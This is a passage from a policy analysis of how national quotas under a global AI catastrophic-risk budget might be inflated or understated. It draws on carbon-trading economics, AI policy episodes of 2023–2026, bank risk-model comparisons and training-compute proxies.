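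The halved price is a general result of the model, but the size of the excess depends on how much firms value extra risk, which nobody has measured for AI developers. The result holds only if nothing outside the two governments limits their totals and both choose at the same time. The original model assumes that firms can cut pollution only by producing less. The 2011 version drops this assumption, so it would also fit a developer that reduces risk through better security or longer testing.

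### Does trade between states raise the total?

A global body could let firms trade allowances only within their own state, but it is disputed whether this would lower the total number issued. *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (Helm, 2003) compares how many allowances governments choose to issue with and without international trade. Trade makes cutting pollution cheaper. But governments that worry less about pollution usually issue more allowances when trade is allowed, because they can sell them, and governments that worry more usually issue fewer, so the total can rise or fall.

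*International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (Godal and Holtsmark, 2010) gives an example with two countries. The first loses 1 for every unit of pollution in the world. The second loses 3, and its cost of cutting pollution rises three times as steeply as the first country's. Without emissions trading, they allow 3 and 1.67 units, or 4.67 in total. With trading, the first country raises its quota to 3.33 and the second lowers its to 0.67, so the total falls to 4.

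Swapping the two countries' harms but not their costs reverses the result. The countries then allow 3.33 units without trade and still allow 4 with it.

Holtsmark and Sommervoll (2008), in *International emissions trading in a non-cooperative equilibrium*, derive the general rule, assuming that each unit of pollution does a constant amount of harm. Let bᵢ be the harm to country i from one more unit, b̄ the average across countries, and cᵢ the steepness of the country's costs. Opening the market changes the total by

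Σ (bᵢ − b̄)/cᵢ

In Godal and Holtsmark's example, this is (1 − 2)/1 + (3 − 2)/3 = −0.67. The total rises if the countries that suffer most also have the flattest costs.

Holtsmark and Sommervoll argue that this is the normal case, because a large country has both more people to suffer harm and more places to cut pollution before the cheap options run out. Small countries therefore issue more permits when they can sell them abroad, large countries issue fewer, and the total rises. If all firms are identical and harm is proportional to a country's size, trade also lowers the countries' combined payoff whenever their sizes differ. The journal article, *International emissions trading* (Holtsmark and Sommervoll, 2012), likewise concludes that trade increases emissions and reduces efficiency.

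In the three-state AI example, this would make State C the main concern, because it has one developer and presumably a small share of the world's harm.

Carbone, Helm and Rutherford's *The Case for International Emission Trade in the Absence of Cooperative Climate Policy* (2008) reaches the opposite conclusion with a simulation of the world economy in 2015. Five regions decide whether to join a proposed trading group and then how many allowances to issue. Without international trade, they cut global emissions by 7.8 percent. The best group that no member wants to leave, made up of western Europe, China and the former Soviet Union, cuts emissions by 14.0 percent. If all five regions took account of the harm they did to one another, the cut would be 21.4 percent.

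Within that group, the former Soviet Union over-allocates, issuing allowances for 121 percent of what its firms would emit with no climate policy. Europe issues allowances for only 28 percent of its no-policy emissions and buys the rest of what it needs, in effect paying the other two regions to cut. China places no value on lower emissions in this simulation, yet it issues only 77 percent, because it sells a lot of allowances and doesn't want to depress the price. One government can therefore over-allocate as part of an arrangement that lowers total emissions, as long as another government issues much less.

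Other groups do worse, such as the United States and the former Soviet Union, which would together cut global emissions by 7.4 percent, less than with no trade. The gains also depend on how much each region will pay for lower emissions, which Carbone and colleagues infer from negotiating positions. When they raise those amounts for China and the former Soviet Union by 50 dollars a ton, trade increases the cut only from 12.8 to 14.7 percent.

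Much of the disagreement depends on which countries can cut emissions cheaply. In the simulation, China can but doesn't value cuts, while Europe values them highly but finds them expensive. Under Holtsmark and Sommervoll's own rule, trade should lower total emissions in that case. Their pessimism depends on large countries having both the cheapest cuts and the most to lose. Nobody knows which pattern applies to AI, because there are no comparable figures for what it costs different states to reduce risk.

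Governments can also favour their firms in ways that a quota doesn't capture. When Godal and Holtsmark let both governments tax or subsidise their own firms' pollution, the benefit of trade disappears. The low-harm country issues 3.5 allowances and subsidises pollution at home, the high-harm country taxes it, and the total returns to 4.67, the same as without trade. They prove that this holds whenever the game has a stable outcome. The country that buys allowances still pays for them, but would be better off staying out. *On the efficiency gains of emissions trading when climate deals are non-cooperative*, a later numerical study by the same two economists, finds that treaties no state wants to leave have few members and achieve practically no cuts.

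A government that could subsidise risky AI development, or relax other rules on it, would have the same freedom even if trade in allowances were limited.

### When an agreement fixes each state's total

In all these models, each government chooses its own total. Under two-level allocation, a global body would set the totals, and the outcome would depend on whether these national caps were binding.

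In the example with equal harm, each government acting alone issues 6.7 allowances. If neither could issue more than 5, the total would fall to 10, which is the best total. A cap of 8 would change nothing even if both obeyed it, because neither wants to issue that many.

Capping only one government achieves much less than capping both. If one is capped at 5, the other raises its quota from 6.7 to 7.5, because allowances are now scarcer and worth more. The total falls from 13.3 to 12.5 (from 1,333 to 1,250 in units of risk), so the uncapped government cancels half of the other's reduction.

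If every national cap binds, a government cannot help its firms at the world's expense. The Kyoto targets imposed binding caps on some EU states from 2008. As Oates (2005) explains in *What Is the EU Emissions Trading System?*, a state that gave more of its fixed total to factories in the carbon market had to control its other sources of emissions more strictly. In the AI example, State A could favour A1 only at the expense of A2 and A3, which would have good reason to object. If a state's cap is too loose to bind, as Lithuania's Kyoto target was, the state can favour one firm without taking anything from others at home.

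*Strategic Behavior, Private Information, and Decentralization in the European Union Emissions Trading System* (Malueg and Yates, 2009) assumes that every national total binds and asks who should divide it. Each state splits its total between a trading sector, whose firms can buy and sell allowances across borders, and a non-trading sector, whose firms cannot. Since total emissions are fixed, only the cost of meeting the target matters.

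If governments know one another's costs and take the allowance price as given, letting them divide allowances between their trading and non-trading sectors achieves the lowest possible total cost. Each government sets its non-trading sector's allowances so that cutting one more ton there costs the market price. Trading firms also cut until one more ton costs that price, so shifting cuts between firms or sectors could not save money. Oates had doubted this result because if a government equalized its two sectors' costs before the market opened, they would be unequal once trading began. In Malueg and Yates's model, governments avoid this problem by anticipating the price.

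Governments that try to influence the price make the division less efficient. A state with a large national quota expects to sell, so it holds allowances back from its trading firms to keep the price up. A state with a small quota expects to buy, so it gives its trading firms too many allowances to push the price down. When governments know one another's costs, these distortions cancel out and the total supply of tradable allowances does not change. But non-trading firms get too many allowances in selling states and too few in buying states, which raises the total cost.

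Even so, states may do better than a central authority because they know more about their own firms. Suppose the global body cannot tell A2 and A3 apart and gives each of them 125 units. State A knows that A2 finds it much harder to reduce risk than A3 does. One more unit is worth 225,000 dollars to A2 and 125,000 to A3, and for each firm this value falls by 1,000 dollars with every unit it receives. State A would move 50 units from A3 to A2, after which a further unit would be worth 175,000 dollars to either firm. This saves 2.5 million dollars, and the two firms' total risk stays at 250 units.

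Trade between the two firms would save the same amount even if no one in government knew their costs, because A2 would offer to buy the 50 units. Local knowledge is therefore worth most where firms cannot trade. In Malueg and Yates's model, when there are many states, nearly all the advantage of national control comes from the non-trading sector. For AI, the argument for national control would be stronger if governments banned trade in risk allowances for security reasons than if they allowed an open market.

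Which system is cheaper when governments do try to influence the price depends on three things:

- **What the central authority knows.** The less it knows about firms' costs, the stronger the case for national control. If it knows as much as the states do, it does at least as well as they would.
- **How unequal the national quotas are.** Equal quotas favour national control, because states then have less to gain from moving the price. Very unequal quotas favour the central authority.
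- **How many states there are.** With many, no single state can move the price much, and national control is cheaper. Central control can win only when there are few.

An AI budget would probably involve few states and very unequal quotas, like the 500, 400 and 100 in the running example, and both features favour central control. But a new global body would know little about developers' costs of reducing risk, which favours the states. Using the model to determine which would matter more would require figures for those costs.

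Malueg and Yates compare only costs, and deliberately leave out governments' concern for the competitiveness of their industries. They also assume that a ton of emissions counts the same everywhere. The case for national control of an AI budget needs the same assumption about units of risk, which would fail if assessors were laxer in some states than in others.

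## Would states inflate quotas for their own AI champions?

Some probably would, especially a state that believes it can win the AI race outright. A national champion is a firm whose success its government treats as a national interest, and the United States and China both tend to see their AI developers this way. Their rivalry is an added reason to inflate quotas, one that European governments never had when they shared out carbon allowances. But a catastrophe would also hit the state that caused it, which is a reason for restraint. Since 2023, governments have mostly loosened rules for their own AI firms or tried to. The United States broke this pattern in 2026 when it restricted who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it left both companies free to keep building more powerful ones.

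### Why rivalry raises the payoff

Few governments have a frontier developer to favour. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, citing private AI investment of 110 billion dollars in the United States and expected AI investment of 98 billion dollars in China in 2025. In Europe's carbon market, all 25 governments had factories and power stations of their own, so each had something to gain from a generous allocation plan. Under an AI budget, most governments would have no developer whose quota they could inflate and good reason to object if others did so, but they would have little leverage over the United States and China.

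Both governments regard AI as essential to their position in the world. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, they are racing for AI so capable that its owner would have an advantage no rival could match, and losing the race looks like a threat to the state's existence. A European government that gave its steelworks too many allowances wanted to keep jobs at home and didn't see its neighbour's steel as a threat.

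The firms also push for larger quotas. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to be the people who believe most in the benefits of advanced AI. He mentions a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. He also warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. A developer can use this argument whenever its government considers a smaller quota.

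In the permit models, each government counts its own firms' profits and its own people's losses, and a foreign firm's success does it no harm in itself. The running example shows what changes when a foreign firm's success does cause harm. State A is considering raising A1's quota from 250 to 300 without reducing A2's or A3's, and State B could do the same for B1. Suppose each extra allowance harms each state's own people by 1, whichever state issues it, so 50 extra allowances harm each state by 50. Suppose also that the firm receiving them gains 40, and that each extra allowance for A1 improves State A's position against State B by 0.5 and worsens State B's by the same amount, with the reverse for B1.

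| What the states do | State A's payoff without rivalry | State A's payoff with rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Neither inflates | 0 | 0 |
| Only State A inflates | −10 | +15 |
| Only State B inflates | −50 | −75 |
| Both inflate | −60 | −60 |

Whatever State B does, State A does better by keeping to its quota if there is no rivalry, and by inflating it if there is. State B faces the same choice, so under rivalry both inflate and both end up at −60. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and the world's risk rises from 1,000 units to 1,100.

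In this example, which uses invented numbers, State A benefits from inflating its quota once it values its lead at more than 0.2 per allowance, the gap between the harm to its people (1) and the gain to its firm (0.8). Rivalry therefore matters most where inflation would otherwise be only slightly unprofitable.

Officials on both sides may also tell themselves that a larger quota at home makes the world safer because their own developers are more careful than the other side's.

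### Why a state might hold back

Poland bears only a small part of the harm from its power stations' emissions, but an AI catastrophe could destroy the state that allowed it. Barnett argues more generally that catastrophically dangerous AI built in any country would threaten every country, including the host state.

A rough calculation shows how strong this restraint could be. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, and the government values each life at 10 million dollars, a little less than American agencies have typically used when weighing safety rules. The loss would be 3.4 quadrillion dollars. Each allowance permits a one-in-a-million chance of that loss and so costs the country 3.4 billion dollars. Fifty extra allowances for A1 would cost 170 billion dollars a year, well above the 110 billion dollars of private AI investment that Wilkinson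 and colleagues report. A government that believed these figures would not inflate its quota for profit, though it might still do so if it feared domination by a rival.

Extra allowances cost the host state much less if catastrophe is defined less severely. The survey of 272 experts on AI risks used a threshold of roughly a million deaths. If those deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, about 40,000 would be American, and 50 extra allowances would cost the United States only about 20 million dollars a year. A frontier developer could easily earn more than that from a faster schedule. The host state's own interest therefore protects the budget only if each allowance represents a risk of something close to national destruction and officials believe the estimate. Officials who consider extinction far-fetched will act as if the smaller figure were correct.

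Voters are another possible restraint, since they may want limits on AI firms even when the government would rather let those firms grow. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although the industry had wanted the ban. Three American states now require frontier developers by law to publish safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal regulation from the advocacy group ARI.

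A government may also distrust its own developers. It will treat a champion's success as a national interest only if it expects to benefit, and a private company with its own views may not deliver that benefit. But distrust doesn't always favour safety. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company had raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. A government that distrusts a cautious developer might move its allowances to a more compliant one. Total risk would stay the same only if assessors had measured both firms' risk correctly.

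### Governments' record since 2023

No state has an AI risk quota to inflate yet, so the closest evidence is how governments have treated their developers under ordinary rules.

| Episode | Direction | Main reasons | What the rules covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany in the AI Act talks, 2023 | Sought looser rules | Protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha | General-purpose models |
| Delays to EU AI Act duties, from 2025 | Looser | Competitiveness, missing standards | High-risk uses, such as hiring |
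| US action against state AI laws, 2025–26 | Looser | Innovation, a single national policy | State rules for AI firms |
| US holds on frontier models, 2026 | Tighter | Fear of cyberattacks, distrust of Anthropic | Who may use finished models |
| China, since 2023 | Both | National strength, political control | Public services, foreign chips |
| US elections, November 2026 | Pressure to tighten | Jobs, electricity bills, children | Nothing so far |

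France and Germany provide the clearest example of governments defending particular AI firms. In late 2023, negotiators on the EU's AI Act were close to agreeing on binding duties for the most powerful general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. Two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied against the duties. Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. One of its advisers and early shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

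The objectors lost on most points. The act sets binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But it exempts open models, which Mistral was then known for, from some of the paperwork. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and most member states had no comparable developer to protect.

Under two-level allocation, France could have raised one firm's quota without anyone else's agreement. Favouritism would also have had fewer drawbacks for France. Weaker duties for Mistral would have meant weaker duties for OpenAI and Google in Europe, because the same law applied to all of them. A quota, by contrast, applies to one firm, so State B can help B1 without helping A1.

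The episode also shows that the link between a firm and its country can be unreliable. In February 2024, a few weeks after member states approved the act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had ended up helping an American company.

The EU has since moved closer to the French and German position. Wilkinson and colleagues say it shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness because of industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025. Europe thus kept the rules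 that apply mainly to American developers and proposed delaying those that many European firms would have to follow. A government protecting its home industry would do the same, but the missing standards alone could explain the delay.

The US federal government tried to remove limits on AI that state legislatures had set. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that an earlier order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates that order to December 2025 and adds that the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach in March 2026. The administration justified this light-touch policy by arguing that too many rules would slow innovation.

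This is a clear case of loosening, but it is imperfect evidence about quotas because the three states' frontier laws do not cap how much risk a developer may create. Overriding them would free firms from disclosure requirements and some legal exposure.

### The American holds of 2026

Federal policy changed direction in the spring. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models.

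Companies fought over the order's terms before Trump signed it. A draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. Trump abandoned that draft, and the order he signed on 2 June asks for a voluntary window of up to 30 days and creates no licensing requirement, Tom's Hardware reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the delay in signing to a fierce debate in which AI companies and sympathetic officials resisted government interference. The same pressure would presumably have pushed a risk quota up.

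Less than two weeks later, the government went far beyond its own order when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it too was restricting a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government had approved about 20 customers. Hours later, Anthropic said it could offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which the company had presented as the safer of its two models, stayed offline.

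Officials gave security as the reason for the export controls, but distrust of Anthropic played a part. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's response to concerns about Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. The government still wanted the technology. In May, Axios had reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company two months earlier.

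The holds are good evidence against the claim that a government in a race will always put its champions first. The administration went ahead despite criticism, and although the holds cost two leading American companies sales just as both were exploring stock market listings. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that the limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the action was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the aim was to beat China. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no danger beyond those already posed by publicly available models, including Chinese ones.

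They are much weaker evidence that it would keep to a risk quota. None of the reported measures limited how fast either company trained its next model or how it used its models internally. ARI points out that a model in internal use can become dangerously capable before the public has access to any version of it. A budget for catastrophic risk would have to count that period, which may be the most dangerous one. Shutting out foreign users also helps a state keep an advantage over its rivals. State A could delay A1's product for a month, sincerely believe it was being strict, and still give A1 too many allowances for training.

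The way the government made these decisions is also a warning. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes them as case-by-case interventions in companies, made without clear rules. In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited two people who said officials had begun to choose which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

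The White House completed its AI testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read it but most open-source developers had not. By mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

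If a government with this much discretion kept its criteria secret, other states would struggle to tell whether it had moved allowances between its own firms or inflated its quota. They would have even fewer public facts to check against if it also stopped publishing assessments of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays reports that the administration told its own evaluation body to do so.

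### Chinese control and American voters

China has supported its AI developers while restricting them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that its AI investment would grow by 48 percent in 2025, and in January of that year the state set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly 8 billion dollars). Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Systems that the public cannot use are exempt, so a developer can train and test a powerful model internally without taking either step. Like the American holds, China's rules apply mainly at release. They are mainly meant to control speech, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

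The Chinese government has also been willing to slow its AI developers down for other goals. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the country's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. This made computing power harder for AI developers to get but helped China's own chipmakers. A state with champions in two industries may sacrifice one to the other, so even a government that openly directs industry won't necessarily protect its AI firms. China's conduct so far shows that it could hold its developers to a strict quota, but not whether it would want to.

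In the United States, the pressure for restraint now comes partly from elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer, an AI policy news site, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI swung few votes outside some local contests. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, and pro-safety groups did well. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although it would need the president's signature.

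Candidates in both parties talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A government could resolve all of those complaints and still understate its developers' catastrophic risk, because voters would have no way of noticing. Limits on new data centres would be an exception, since they would slow training whatever their purpose. The elections have not changed any rules so far. They suggest that public opinion may restrain American firms, though only some of those restraints would matter for a risk budget.

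### Do state-owned or well-connected firms get more?

A government that owned part of a developer would share its profits, so it might give that developer a larger quota. Trump has suggested a public stake in leading AI companies. Carbon markets should offer a test of this, because European governments owned many power companies when they were handing out free allowances.

The research does not settle whether state-owned firms received more allowances. *Ownership and environmental regulation* (Clo, Ferraris and Florio, 2017) studied 29 European power markets from 1990 to 2012 and found that more public ownership went with lower emissions and less carbon per unit of electricity. This remained true after the carbon market opened in 2005, although the market itself had little effect because allocation was lax. The study measured the power sector's emissions, so it can't show who received the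 allowances. It does count against the assumption that a state-owned firm will pollute up to whatever limit it gets.

State-controlled firms may also respond less to the price of an allowance. In *Revisiting Cap-and-Trade in Presence of Publicly Owned Polluters*, Baranek, Boffa and Kastl found that government-controlled companies in Italy's electricity market did not build the carbon price into their bids between 2006 and 2018. The two studies suggest that state-owned firms respond less to prices and more to their owners' wishes. If so, public ownership of AI developers would make it easier for a government to get what it already wanted, whether that was restraint or winning. It would also make trade in risk allowances less useful, since trade depends on firms caring what an allowance is worth.

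The evidence on political connections is better, and nearly all of it comes from Britain. The British government published provisional allocations based on technical projections, then let firms appeal. The economist Ashwin Rode compared each firm's provisional and final allocations to separate the effect of politics from that of need. He found that firms with financial links to more members of the House of Commons received significantly larger final allocations, after accounting for their provisional allocations, industry and finances. He estimates that the contest for allowances wasted at least 137 million euros.

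Electoral geography seems to have mattered less. Melnick (2024), in *Domestic Politics in the European Union's Emissions Trading System*, found that British plants in constituencies held by the governing party received 16.8 percent more free allowances than others. Plants in closely contested constituencies also received more, by 2.6 percent for each percentage point by which the contest was closer. Neither result is statistically significant.

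Britain's national total was still strict, so a state can favour some firms even under a tight cap, leaving smaller quotas for less connected firms.

States might also inflate quotas for foreign-owned firms. Melnick reports a 2023 finding by Bayer that governments gave more allowances to firms with foreign headquarters, which could more credibly threaten to move their business elsewhere. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, a leading developer with an American owner, and could face the same threat. So could State C, whose only developer might threaten to move to State A unless it got a larger quota.

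### When inflation becomes more or less likely

Whether a state would inflate its quota depends largely on whether its government thinks a lead in AI would be permanent. In the example with rivalry, State A gains 15 a year by inflating alone. If State B notices after a year and matches it, both lose 60 in every year that follows. A government that expects the competition to continue for decades would have to be very short-sighted to accept that exchange. But if State A believes that one year's lead will settle the contest for good, State B's retaliation comes too late to matter. The belief that AI will bring decisive power therefore encourages inflation more than rivalry itself does. Because that belief usually comes with greater fear of catastrophe, a government could be both more afraid of AI and more determined to get it first.

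Retaliation also requires State B to notice, and State A can understate A1's risk without changing any published quota.

Inflation is also more likely where a single champion dominates the domestic industry, where its rivals have merged with it, or where the national total is large enough to satisfy every developer. If State A favours A1 at the expense of A2 and A3, those two know enough about the business to complain effectively. State C has only one developer, so nobody at home would object on commercial grounds.

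Governments restrain AI development more readily when they can see the danger. The American government spent 2025 removing rules, but began holding back models within months of a warning that one of them could help attack computer networks. Officials could understand that threat and trace it to a particular model. Wilkinson and colleagues think that serious international limits may become possible only after a crisis. Loss of control may give no such warning, and Barnett argues that nobody can reliably tell in advance when AI development will pass a point of no return. A government is thus most likely to inflate quotas before the first serious accident, when its officials still regard the harm as hypothetical and companies are already profiting from moving faster.

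## Could anyone tell that a national AI quota was too generous?

Other governments could easily spot a state that published too large a quota, but they would struggle to catch one that met its quota by understating its developers' risk. Europe's surplus of carbon allowances came to light in 2006 because factories had measured their emissions. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, even after the year has ended. Banks also estimate their own risks, and they disagree about the same borrowers despite long records of past defaults. Regulators could count training compute instead, which is easier to check, but inspectors in 2026 can verify only part of it, and developers get more from the same compute each year as algorithms improve.

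### What a quiet year proves

Suppose an inspector wants to confirm, from experience alone, that the world's yearly risk is below the example budget of 1 in 1,000. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of p or more with 95 percent confidence, the inspector needs a run of quiet years so long that it would have had at most a 5 percent chance of happening at that risk:

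(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this is 2.9957 ÷ 0.0010005, or 2,995 years.

| Yearly risk to rule out | Units of risk | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 29 |

Even a risk a hundred times the budget would take 29 quiet years to rule out. A shorter record provides little evidence. An observer who considers true totals of 1,000 and 2,000 units equally likely should, after ten quiet years, favour the lower figure by only about 50.3 to 49.7.

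Small amounts of inflation are even harder to detect. If states had raised the total from 1,000 units to 1,100, a statistician would need about 640,000 years of records, containing about 700 catastrophes, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the same level of confidence. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers change their methods every few months.

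Near misses would be more common than catastrophes, and a regulator could learn from them. But to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the number of near misses, the regulator would have to know how many near misses normally precede a catastrophe, and there is no record that shows this.

### Halving one firm's estimate

Suppose State A's regulator records the risk of A1, which has a quota of 250, at half the true figure. A1 could then take twice as much risk and still appear to comply. Or A1 could keep its risk the same, and State A could move the 125 allowances that A1 no longer seems to need to A2.

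| | Recorded, if A1 expands | Actual | Recorded, if A2 gets the spare allowances | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 250 | 500 | 125 | 250 |
| A2 | 150 | 150 | 275 | 275 |
| A3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| States B and C | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| World | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,125 |

The world's risk rises to 1 in 800 in the first case and about 1 in 890 in the second, while State A's published quota stays at 500. If firms could trade across borders, A1 could also sell the 125 spare allowances abroad.

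State A would have had to publish a quota of 750 to get the first result openly, and States B and C would have objected at once. They could answer the halved estimate only with another estimate. By contrast, when Poland asked for too many carbon allowances, the European Commission could point to verified emissions from Polish installations.

State A could report a low risk for A1 without lying. Five competent assessors might examine A1 and honestly put its risk at 125, 180, 250, 340 and 500 units. If the regulator appoints the first assessor, it gets a figure half the size of the middle estimate. Averaging all five would give 279, but State A could still influence the average by choosing the assessors.

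Good access to a developer narrows this range less than one might hope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret it. They were assessing something already happening inside one company, which should be easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

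Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. Under a risk budget, States B and C would see the conclusions but have to trust that the withheld evidence supported them. State A would have a legitimate reason to withhold it, since details that justify a risk estimate can also help a rival catch up.

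### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulation already lets firms estimate the risk that counts against a limit. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The amount it needs depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Many large banks calculate the weights with their own models, which national supervisors approve. A bank with a more optimistic model can lend more on the same capital. This puts the bank in much the same position as A1 and its supervisor in much the same position as State A.

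In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, tested how far the models agreed. In one exercise, reported that January (Basel Committee, 2013), 15 international banks calculated the risk of a hypothetical trading portfolio. The second exercise is closer to the AI problem, because it covered borrowers that rarely default. *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (Basel Committee, 2013) compared estimates from 32 large international banks for the same governments, banks and companies. Each bank estimated how likely a borrower was to default and what share of the loan the bank would lose if the borrower did.

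The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed on how risky those borrowers were. For some outliers, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10 percent by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

A bank with 10 in capital and 100 in risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10 percent. With the same capital, it would report 12 percent if it counted those assets as 83, and 8 percent if it counted them as 125. The strictest outlier therefore counted about one and a half times as much risk as the most lenient. If A1's regulator were as lenient as the most lenient outlier, A1 could impose 300 units of risk and have only 250 charged against its quota.

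The comparison can't show which banks were right, or whether the lenient ones were self-serving. The Committee also looked at more than 100 banks' actual assets and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. But the exercise suggests that assessors could agree on which AI developers are most dangerous and still get the world's total risk badly wrong. A global budget adds up amounts of risk, so it needs more than a reliable ranking.

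AI risk estimates would probably vary more than the banks' did, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. The banks' estimates differed most for loans to governments, and the Committee suggested that a shortage of past defaults was one reason. Their estimates were closest for loans to companies, which default more often.

Regulators have since restricted the models. In reforms completed in December 2017, the Basel Committee stopped banks from using their own loss estimates for loans to other banks and large companies, and set minimum values for many of the default probabilities they enter. It also introduced an output floor, which will eventually require a bank to count at least 72.5 percent of the risk-weighted assets that a standard formula would give, even if its own models produce a lower figure.

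If a standard formula put A1's risk at 250 units, the same floor would prevent State A from recording less than 181. That would undo almost half of the understatement in the example. But bank regulators already had a standard formula, with fixed weights for each type of loan. For AI, the only candidates for such a formula are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the risk.

### Compute as a substitute for risk

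Training compute is the most common proxy in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which limit training compute, measured as the total operations in a training run. These four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a way to pause AI development worldwide, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

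| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No separate level |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The strictest ban starts at a thousandth of the compute that the two most lenient ones allow. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, which is a developer's evidence that its system is safe enough. They use compute limits because too little is known about AI safety to work out how one country would verify another's safety case.

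The global body could turn a compute limit into a quota by fixing the number of operations each allowance covers. If it set that number at 10^24, an invented figure, A1's 250 allowances would cover 2.5 × 10^26 operations a year. State A could no longer skew the estimate by choosing a friendly assessor, because an operation count is a matter of fact, and an inspector could in principle expose a false one.

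The charge would soon be out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Epoch AI separates this effect from the growth in compute by combining models' test results with data on their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that continued, A1's allowance would have to shrink to about 4.2 × 10^25 operations after one year and 6.9 × 10^24 after two to keep its models' capability constant. At that rate, the gap between the strictest and the most lenient ban in the table amounts to less than four years of progress.

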